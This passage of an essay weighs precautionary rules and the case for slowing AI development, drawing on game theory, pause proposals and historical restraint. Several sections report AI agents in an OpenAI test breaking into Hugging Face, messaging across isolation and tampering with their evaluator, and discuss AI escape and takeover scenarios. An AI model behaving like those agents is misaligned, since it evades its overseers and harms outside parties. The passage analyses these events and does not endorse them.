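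X-rays support his argument less than he thinks. They injured and killed some of the people who first worked with them, including one of Thomas Edison's assistants, and hospitals now use them behind lead shields. A rule requiring shields from the start would have saved lives, and people could still have used X-rays.

Max More would consider restrictions only when a harm has both "significant probability and severity", and he gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones. That is reasonable for pollutants, because doctors can count the people who become ill. But a technology that could kill everyone would remain a hypothetical threat until it did so. More also hopes that people will learn by acting, but they can learn only from mistakes they survive, and Verdon's argument for variance has the same limit.

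### Nuclear power as a test

Suppose a government in 1960 had to choose between nuclear reactors and coal. Nobody could have proved reactors harmless, so under the strong precautionary principle the government would have chosen coal. Nobody could have proved coal harmless either, but the principle would not have required proof because coal-fired power stations already existed.

That would have been a serious mistake. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people for each terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03, accidents included. A large reactor produces roughly eight terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill about 200 people a year. Excessive fear can also do harm after an accident. The Soviet authorities relocated 400,000 people after Chernobyl, and Sunstein doubts that this was justified on health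 grounds, given the anxiety, depression and suicides that relocation can cause.

More's rule does much better on whether to build reactors. London's smog had killed thousands of people in a few days in December 1952, so coal was known to be dangerous, while meltdowns were still hypothetical. But his rule does worse on how to build the reactors. No commercial plant had suffered a serious meltdown by 1960, so a company could have argued that a thick containment building was an expensive defence against an unproven risk. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted and the containment kept nearly all the radioactive material inside, but Chernobyl had no such building. The Rio rule gives the best result, because it would have let the government approve reactors and still insist on containment.

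These figures leave out nuclear weapons. India's first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. If civil nuclear technology has made nuclear war even slightly more likely, that added risk could outweigh all the lives saved from coal smoke. No nuclear war has occurred since 1945, but the deaths counted so far can't show how likely one is.

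Philosophers have also used nuclear power to illustrate maximin. Jon Elster argued for the rule in 1983, in a discussion of energy where he dismissed sun, wind and water as no more than "interesting side options". Gardiner later suggested genetically modified crops as a suitable case. Sunstein now says that both examples "look badly out of date". The usefulness of a rule about worst cases depends on how well people understand the alternatives, and their understanding may prove wrong within a few decades.

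More's rule would fail a similar test on asbestos. Doctors were reporting lung disease among asbestos workers by the early twentieth century, but Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999. The illness can take decades to appear, so people who waited for proof kept exposing others.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a common difficulty in regulating technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, the technology is so much a part of their lives that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, a city council could have kept cars off most streets, but had little reason to. A council today knows about the accidents and the fumes, but many of its voters can't buy food without driving.

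Regulators who follow the strong precautionary principle act early, when they know least, while those who follow More wait for evidence and may then be unable to do much with it. Land describes the same dilemma when he says that a society starts to discuss acceleration "just in time to be too late", but he leaves no period in which it knows enough and can still act.

There is often a period when a new technology's harm can be detected and stopped before it becomes widespread. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no cases, so careful testing will probably miss the problem. If the first 100,000 patients then take the drug while doctors keep records, about ten will fall ill, and the regulator can withdraw it before millions have taken it. This works because the harm shows up quickly, in a few people at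 a time. It would not have worked for asbestos, and it wouldn't work for a machine that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over.

Collingridge himself advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct cheaply. Nuclear power does badly by this standard because a plant costs billions and takes years to build, whereas a town can add solar panels a few at a time. AI companies face a similar choice, because they can withdraw a model that runs only on their own computers but can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

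### Choosing what to speed up

All these rules treat one technology at a time. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He later conjectured that as long as science continues, people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible. If he is right, people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive, but not which ones will eventually exist.

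Suppose engineered plagues become possible in ten years and a reliable defence in fifteen, and that each undefended year carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 5 per cent. Developing the defence three years sooner cuts it to about 2 per cent, and so does delaying the plagues by three years. Someone who wants to reduce the risk can therefore work on whichever is easier, and speeding up the defence doesn't require stopping anybody.

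That option appeals to people who like technology and distrust governments. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, developed it in "My techno-optimism" in late 2023, shortly after Andreessen's manifesto, and called his position d/acc. Unchained quotes him explaining that this means "defensive" acceleration, or perhaps "decentralized" or "differential" acceleration. He thinks these ideas belong together. Where defence is easy, as it was in the mountains of Switzerland, small communities can protect themselves without submitting to a powerful ruler, and nobody gains much by attacking them.

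Buterin's examples include better vaccines, cleaner indoor air, software that programmers can prove free of certain errors, and systems that let social media users correct misleading posts. Unlike Andreessen, he doesn't expect profit to produce the right mix. An air filter in a railway station protects everyone who walks through, whether or not they paid for it, so a company that sells filters will install fewer than the public needs. He is therefore interested in new ways of funding such goods. Investors have become involved too, and 80,000 Hours introduced its interview with him by advertising a start-up programme called def/acc.

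### Tools that serve both sides

The main objection is that many tools are equally useful for attack and defence. Even missile defence can help an attacker, since a country with a perfect system could strike its neighbours without fear of retaliation. Buterin acknowledges this problem. He has pointed out that Ukraine destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with almost no navy, an apparent success for defence, but he warned that someone who develops weapons because of the war in Ukraine may see people use them very differently in Gaza a year later.

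The objection is stronger for some technologies than for others. Air filters are hard to misuse. Vaccine research is more ambiguous, because scientists who study how a virus escapes immunity may learn how to help it escape. An AI that searches software for security holes can help attackers as well as the software's owner, and which side benefits more depends partly on how reliable the AI is. If a program has 100 serious holes and its owner's tool has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, there is still a 63 per cent chance that it misses at least one, and an attacker needs only one. At 99.99 per cent, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. The same kind of tool could therefore favour attackers for some years and defenders later, as it improves.

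Buterin answers that an attacker's advantage in one field need not be fatal if defence is strong in others. Defenders might fail to keep a virus out of the country, for example, but still stop it with clean air and fast vaccines. This is plausible for viruses, but a superintelligence would be harder to contain this way because it could look for the weakest field and attack there.

Safety research can have mixed effects. Researchers at AI companies developed ways of training language models on human feedback partly to make them do what people want. The same methods helped turn the models into popular products, which brought in money for building more powerful ones. Bostrom's plan needs research that brings safety forward by more than it brings the danger forward, and researchers can't always tell in advance whether theirs will do this.

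In January 2025, Buterin added two measures that go beyond speeding up defences. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that he wants to make AI's users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm, and to prepare a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful with harms it could afford to pay for. The pause is meant for dangers such as extinction, after which no court could collect damages.

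Buterin's design for controlling large AI chips also brings back the central power that d/acc was supposed to avoid. The chips would run only while several international bodies kept approving them, and each approval would cover every such chip in the world or none. The bodies could not switch off only one country's chips, but they could still threaten to switch off everyone's.

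## The case for restraint in AI development

Buterin would keep his switch for an emergency. Many AI safety researchers want developers to slow down before there is one, because a sufficiently capable system might stop anyone from reaching the switch. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers may soon build systems far more capable than people.
2. Nobody can yet verify that such systems will do what their makers intend.
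3. Some of the possible failures would be permanent.
4. More time would make those failures less likely.
5. So developers should wait, or at least slow down.

The first four steps are claims about AI and the people who build it. Step (5) also depends on how much is lost by waiting, so people who accept the first four steps can still disagree about how long to wait.

### How soon

The evidence for (1) comes mainly from programming. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Some of that code helps build the next Claude, so this is an early form of the loop in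 which AI improves AI.

These are a company's figures about its own product, and a programmer who writes most of the code may still leave the important decisions to someone else. Results were much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on real projects from fields such as architecture and video game development. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported in late 2025 that the best agent could fully complete only 2.5 per cent of the projects. That figure may be out of date by now, and the newsletter also noted steady improvement. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If the solution is correct, AI has solved a problem that no mathematician had been able to solve.

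Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects machines to become as clever as a cat first and then improve gradually, with engineers adding guardrails along the way. That would be reassuring if the steps were slow, but if AI takes over AI research, the later steps may come much faster than the earlier ones.

### What tests can't show

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They attacked systems that nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated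 from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined in the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

This behaviour fits Omohundro's account. Nobody gave the agents the goal of attacking a company, but breaking in served the goal they had. The incident supports (2), because OpenAI trained these systems but didn't foresee what they would do.

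It is less clear what kind of failure it was. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says that such hacks may show a technology nobody controls or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence", and that the difference is irrelevant for his purposes. It matters a good deal for (2). If OpenAI simply left a security gap, better security would solve much of the problem, but if its agents would keep looking for gaps, they would need to find only one.

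In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a Google DeepMind researcher who uses the name Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a thousand, but only in situations like the tests. A system that would misbehave only if it could seize something valuable may never get that chance in a test, because the testers can't safely offer it.

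Some pessimists make (2) so strong that it undermines the rest of the argument. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. If developers must meet that standard, waiting won't help, because they will never meet it. Yampolskiy thinks a pause until safety is provable would be necessary, but that a worldwide one isn't feasible.

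The argument works better with a more ordinary standard, like the one regulators apply to aircraft, which rarely crash despite having bugs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, since nobody has yet shown that careful work can align a superintelligence.

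### Failures without a second chance

Extinction is permanent, so the dispute about (3) concerns whether smaller failures would give people enough warning to prevent it. LeCun points to jet engines, which engineers refined for decades without starting from a general theory of safety. As the engines got better, they also got safer. Yampolskiy replies that this approach works only if someone survives a failure to learn from it.

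LeCun also expects many groups to build AI systems, so that the good ones can stop any that go rogue. The protection this gives depends on whether the systems would fail together. If each of ten systems has a 10 per cent chance of going rogue and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten go rogue is one in ten billion. If they share a flaw because their makers trained them in similar ways, that chance could be as high as 10 per cent. The Hugging Face attack is a discouraging example, since more than half of the agents took part.

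In other respects the attack supports LeCun. Hugging Face disclosed it within days, nobody died, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents. But OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that the company worked out that its agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A more capable group of agents might have hidden the attack from both companies.

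Amodei made a more specific forecast in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months powerful misaligned agents could create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Civilization would recover, but engineers might spend years cleaning up those computers.

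### What the time would be for

Amodei believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into what can go wrong, which makes a delay now more useful than an earlier one would have been. One commenter Mowshowitz quotes thinks that pausing for a year at the time of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He has since been shocked by how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers he knows, and now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome.

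The break-even formula for people now alive gives the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify Amodei's two-year delay. If the risk is 10 per cent, the delay must bring it below about 8.6 per cent to be worthwhile. If the risk is only 2 per cent, the delay must bring it below about 0.5 per cent. A delay that would "greatly reduce" the risk is therefore worthwhile at 10 per cent but might not be at 2 per cent.

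Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that developers would use the extra time on anything that works. He thinks human security measures will be futile once machines are improving themselves in earnest, and that stronger oversight doesn't solve the problem either. If he is right, a short delay only postpones the disaster, and (4) supports a much longer delay. A delay also helps only if developers change what they do during it. A company that agrees not to train larger models for a year, but spends the year designing them, will have a dangerous system almost as soon as it would have without the agreement.

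### From a pause to pacing

The first widely known call for restraint was "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. But six months could have passed without anybody learning how to make a safer system, and the letter set no test that developers had to pass before they resumed. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little.

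In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask governments to agree on an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, binding on states as well as companies. Inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips, and they suggest that nobody be allowed more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also ban research into more efficient methods, because it would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. The halt has no end date or stated test for ending it, although they hope that people with enhanced intelligence might one day solve the alignment problem. These terms make sense if superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, but someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent would be giving up a great deal to avoid it.

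The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a much shorter statement, which had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety reported on it. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. They didn't say who should impose the ban, but only governments could enforce one. The conditions for resuming development are clearer than in the earlier calls, and requiring public support addresses Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. The ban would also leave researchers free to use narrower AI to look for drugs. Its main weakness is that somebody would have to identify a system as a superintelligence before it was built.

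The next call came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the United States government to back international work on technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The tools are for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop yet, so they set no duration and no condition for resuming.

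The signatories want to give something up now to keep the option of acting later, which is Sunstein's argument about the dam applied to AI. This aim also made the statement easy to sign. One OpenAI employee, who writes as viemccoy, assured his accelerationist followers that he shared their goal of eliminating death and disease and would fight to keep any pause from becoming permanent. Another, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder.

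About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed the statement, as did 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces. People who didn't sign may have agreed with it, or may never have seen it, so these figures are a poor measure of opinion in the companies. The seniority of the signatories is more informative. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that founders and chief scientists now champion a cause that once belonged to AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres, and that OpenAI helped to shape the statement's wording.

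Soares thought the signatories' wording was far too soft. They began by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this was not guaranteed. He replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2 to 20 per cent or over 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. That is true, but closing most bridges delays drivers by only a few minutes. Andreessen would compare AI to a bridge that leads to a hospital, and in that case a risk at the lower end of the range might not justify a long closure.

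Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. He asks companies to admit permanent outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for the others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He adds the condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies.

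Amodei's version would let training continue, and companies would move ahead once they had taken enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators had confirmed it. He hopes for a year or two but sets no fixed period. His November sequel turns this into principles for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Sceptics have noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto reports views of the proposal ranging from a marketing ploy to "nowhere near enough". Amodei has an interest in slowing his rivals, but since 2023 people with no AI company to sell have been asking for more restraint than he does.

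Elon Musk endorsed the call but interpreted it differently. He thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminals who use AI, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test inside OpenAI.

### Whether the risk can be tested

Andreessen rejects the whole argument because he thinks its claims about catastrophe can't be tested. *Why They Disagree*, by Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak, looks for the source of such disagreements in 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show on which both Andreessen and Yudkowsky had appeared. Two language models independently reduced each argument to a conclusion and a list of premises, supplying unstated premises where the reasoning needed them. They labelled every premise as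 a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment, and a third model reconciled the results.

The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for conflicts between their premises. They called a conflict a root if it didn't depend on an earlier one. Andreessen and Yudkowsky had four conflicts. The two roots were whether arguments for AI risk have any testable content and whether Yudkowsky's account of how an AI would escape makes sense. Their disagreements about whether an escaped AI would kill everyone and about what counts as science follow from those two. Truong and her co-authors conclude that the apparent dispute about the future is partly about what kind of claim people may use as evidence.

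Across the podcast, guests who disagreed about extinction mostly disagreed about causes, and the researchers found little disagreement about values. Optimists thought engineers design an AI's behaviour, while pessimists thought much of it emerges in ways its designers can't anticipate.

Two human reviewers checked the models' work on thirty interview summaries in June 2026 and accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation. But models had also written the summaries, so this check would have missed anything the summaries left out. The finding about values also needs some care. Speakers left more than 90 per cent of their value judgments unstated, and the models filled them in. Because this method assumes agreement where people are silent, it will tend to find agreement. For Yampolskiy, for instance, the models supplied the premise that the destruction of humanity is bad. He surely believes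 this, but Land rejects it.

Events since those interviews have weakened Andreessen's first charge. Yudkowsky had claimed that an AI able to find security flaws would use them to reach the internet instead of asking people for help, which nobody could check at the time. In 2026 a group of agents broke out of a test through flaws in other people's security, which is roughly the first half of his story. Amodei's warning about botnets includes a date, but he said only that they *could* appear, so their absence wouldn't refute him. The second half of Yudkowsky's story, from escape to extinction, remains untested. Andreessen's forecast that machines much cleverer than people will keep serving them is also untested, so a rule against untested claims would exclude both.

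Andreessen also charges that pessimists imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. These traits are compatible under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because a machine can be brilliant at achieving its goal even if the goal is foolish.

### A normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, since even a very capable system can do little damage until somebody gives it access to money or machinery. They think people will withhold that access until the system has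 proved reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restraint. Resilience means preparing to absorb and recover from failures, including ones nobody predicted. For example, a bank can limit an AI agent to the accounts it needs for its task, keep a record of what it does and be ready to cut it off. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because everyone would then depend on those few never making a mistake.

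Resilience worked reasonably well for Hugging Face. The attack is harder to reconcile with the rest of their view, because the agents got in without anyone giving them access, and the attack didn't depend on how fast hospitals and banks adopt AI. AI companies can use a new system for their own research on the day they finish training it, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow the feedback loop that worries the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier".

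The two approaches are partly compatible. A year's delay would give banks and hospitals more time to strengthen their defences, and better defences would make failures less harmful. The approaches conflict over failures that no defence could survive. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are too speculative to justify costly restrictions, so their disagreement with Amodei depends mostly on (3).

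### The doomed climber

An odder objection comes from three philosophers who accept that AI might destroy humanity. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. They argue that safety work on AI may do the same:

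1. A serious safety failure will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures put off the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the attack on Hugging Face doesn't count. Suppose the damage a system would do starts at one unit and doubles every year, and the system has a 60 per cent chance of failing in any year. The first failure does three units of damage on average. If a safety measure lowers the yearly chance to 55 per cent, the average rises to 5.5 units.

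An optimist can deny the first premise. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance that the system ever fails is only about 19 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people, which limits its reliability, and that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, just as a smaller bullseye is harder to hit. This is a serious difficulty, because if human error keeps the yearly chance of failure from falling below 1 per cent, the system will more likely than not fail within a century.

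It is also a mistake to judge a policy only by the first failure. Their own example is a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving only the village would make the first successful attack much larger, but someone who could save only the village obviously should. They answer that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is coming, and that an early disaster might prevent a later one by frightening people into action. But an accident can frighten people into action without killing 10,000 of them. The attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down.

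A third reply is to limit the damage when AI fails, like softening a climber's fall. They doubt that this would do much against a final catastrophe, because repairing damage takes far more precision than causing it. But they concede that a measure can both prevent a fall and break it. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, make climbing easier and give a falling climber something to grab. Strict limits on what an AI agent can reach might work the same way.

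The argument made by Cappelen and his colleagues is a bigger problem for some kinds of restraint than for others. If developers pause, improve their safety methods and then build more powerful systems, the first failure may involve a more powerful system and do more damage, and the pause will have helped bring that about. That is a risk for Amodei's plan and for the six-month letter. It is no objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want developers to stop building more powerful systems. Cappelen and his colleagues say that the consequences of their argument could include a ban on certain kinds of AI research.

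## Whether anyone can slow AI down

A year's delay is worth arguing about only if somebody can cause it. Land's feedback argument depends on the claim that nobody can, and many people who fear AI half accept it. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies where AI is heading, objected to this resignation in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022). People who expect someone to build a machine that will destroy humanity often respond by trying to build a safer one first. She thought it was at least as obvious to try not to build the dangerous one. Matuschak, in notes also titled *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, highlights her point that AI researchers set themselves colossal technical goals but become very modest when someone suggests slowing down.

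Refuting the claim of inevitability doesn't require stopping AI forever. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so a delay of that length at all the leading developers would be enough for his purposes.

### Two developers

Suppose two companies are close to building a very powerful system. Each has to decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to hold back or race. The table shows one company's payoff.

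| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each company therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each company would do better by breaking it.

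Now suppose that a company racing alone has an even chance of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with a payoff of 0. Its average payoff falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it would get if both companies held back. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back brings 3q on average, while racing brings 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A company should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Without the danger, racing brings 1 + 3q, which is more than 3q for any value of q.

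In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) pointed out that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. That is a reason to count the danger from AI when weighing whether to race.

With these numbers, the danger changes a company's choice once it passes 25 per cent, because 4(1 − p) then falls below 3. But the table gives losing to a rival the same score as a disaster, which is odd. If a disaster scores −10 instead of 0, the danger only has to pass about 7 per cent. A company that puts the risk at 2 per cent still does best by racing, though, so a rival that puts it at 50 per cent can't rely on the first company to hold back. The companies therefore need to agree roughly about the danger as well as trust each other. Accidents that everyone can see, such as the attack on Hugging Face, may do more than arguments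 to produce that agreement.

It is also harder for a company to trust that all its rivals will hold back when there are more of them. The engineer who needed all nine of her colleagues to refuse had the same problem. If a company needs four rivals to hold back and thinks each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is below half, so it races.

Inspection can replace some of this trust. In the two-company example without the shared danger, inspectors might have a two-in-three chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other company to start racing too, in which case both get 1. Cheating on an honest rival would then be worth 2 on average instead of 4, and the honest company would average two-thirds instead of nothing. Holding back would be better whenever q is above a quarter, so a company could accept such a deal even if it thought its rival would probably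 cheat.

### When rivals know too much

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more detailed model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on precautions.

In the two-team case, each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without disaster. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the higher score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

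If the leading team is ahead by 0.2 in skill and chooses a safety level of s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just under s − 0.2, and then expects to get about s − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It will stay behind only if (1 − e)s is at least s − 0.2, so the leader can keep its lead only if s is at most 0.2/e. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be perfectly safe and still win. If e is 0.5, the leader has to run a 60 per cent risk of disaster, and if e is 1, so that each team minds losing as much as catastrophe, the risk is 80 per cent.

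*Racing to the precipice* finds that extra teams and extra enmity can each make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Information about the teams' capabilities can also raise the risk. This surprised Armstrong and his colleagues, but two teams that know they are almost level have an obvious reason to cut corners. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.01 can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than 1 per cent.

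Whether this counts against inspection seems to depend on what the inspectors report. A company can take precautions without losing ground if it learns that its rival is taking them too, but it has a reason to hurry if it learns that the rival is a week behind. AI companies mostly publish information about who is ahead. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it announced that the model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Evaluators inside the companies could instead certify the precautions and keep the scores private.

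### Moloch

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls traps of this kind "multipolar traps". Competitors who sacrifice something valuable gain an advantage, and the others must sacrifice it too or lose. Alexander (2014) thinks these traps explain much of what is wrong with the world. In *Meditations on Moloch*, he named them after the god to whom ancient people supposedly sacrificed their children, borrowing the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

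One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm earns $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, none makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month. If everybody runs one, each farm earns $700. An owner who switches his off earns $999 and the rest earn $699. Others copy him, and eventually the lake is as dirty as before, though every owner would prefer it clean.

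Alexander agrees with Land that competition, left alone, eliminates whatever doesn't help somebody win. They also agree that advanced machines could extend this to people, who would no longer be needed even as workers and customers. Land advises complying with whatever wins, but Alexander refuses because what wins may contain nothing of value. He uses Bostrom's picture of a "Disneyland without children", an economy full of technical marvels with nobody conscious left to enjoy them. A person can therefore accept Land's whole account of competition and still oppose the process it describes.

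His own remedy is a "Gardener", a superintelligence that has human values and is strong enough that nothing can outcompete it. He also considers an authoritarian state that would shut out competition, but expects less restrained foreigners to defeat it. The Gardener has a similar weakness, because people would have to hold off competition long enough to build it. If a company takes two extra years to give its machine the right values, a competitor may build a superintelligence first.

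*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, says that Alexander is too pessimistic because he assumes people are completely selfish, and that supposing they are 95 per cent selfish would be enough to avoid his conclusion. In the lake example this isn't obviously enough. The owner who turns off his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 between them. If he cares about other people's money one-twentieth as much as his own, he counts their loss as about $50, which is less than his gain, so he still turns it off. Nintil's point works better for AI. An extinction would kill over eight billion people, so even a slightly kind executive has ample reason to stop, provided he believes that his own company is adding to the risk. Executives who race usually deny that, saying that somebody worse would build the machine anyway.

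The owners could also ask the local government to make filters compulsory, which is how people usually escape such traps. This is harder when the competitors are governments, so the record of what governments and their scientists have given up is better evidence than the lake example or the table.

### Technologies people did without

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, although many at the time thought their development inevitable. He has listed about 160 candidates and said that many need much more analysis.

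A technology belongs on a list of successful restraint only if it would otherwise have succeeded. Electric cars lost out to petrol cars early in the twentieth century, but their batteries were heavy and weak, so that was hardly restraint. Nobody can infer how often restraint succeeds from a list of successes alone, but a few sound cases would refute the claim that it never does.

Grace's essay names several technologies that people have held back, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and the genetic engineering of humans. The last supports her case especially well because many countries have avoided it without a treaty requiring them to, even though it might have made them more competitive.

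The best-known voluntary pause began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying toxin genes or tumour-virus genes might escape and infect people. Biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules requiring stricter containment for riskier work. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared infections did not appear.

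This was a real pause with a purpose and a condition for ending it, which is roughly what Amodei wants. But it lasted only months, few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public money. Even so, the rules came under strain as soon as laboratories had something valuable to compete for. In 1977 a university team in San Francisco racing to clone the gene for insulin used a carrier molecule before the government had certified it. The team later destroyed the material and started again. AI companies are competing for far more money, and none of them needs a government grant.

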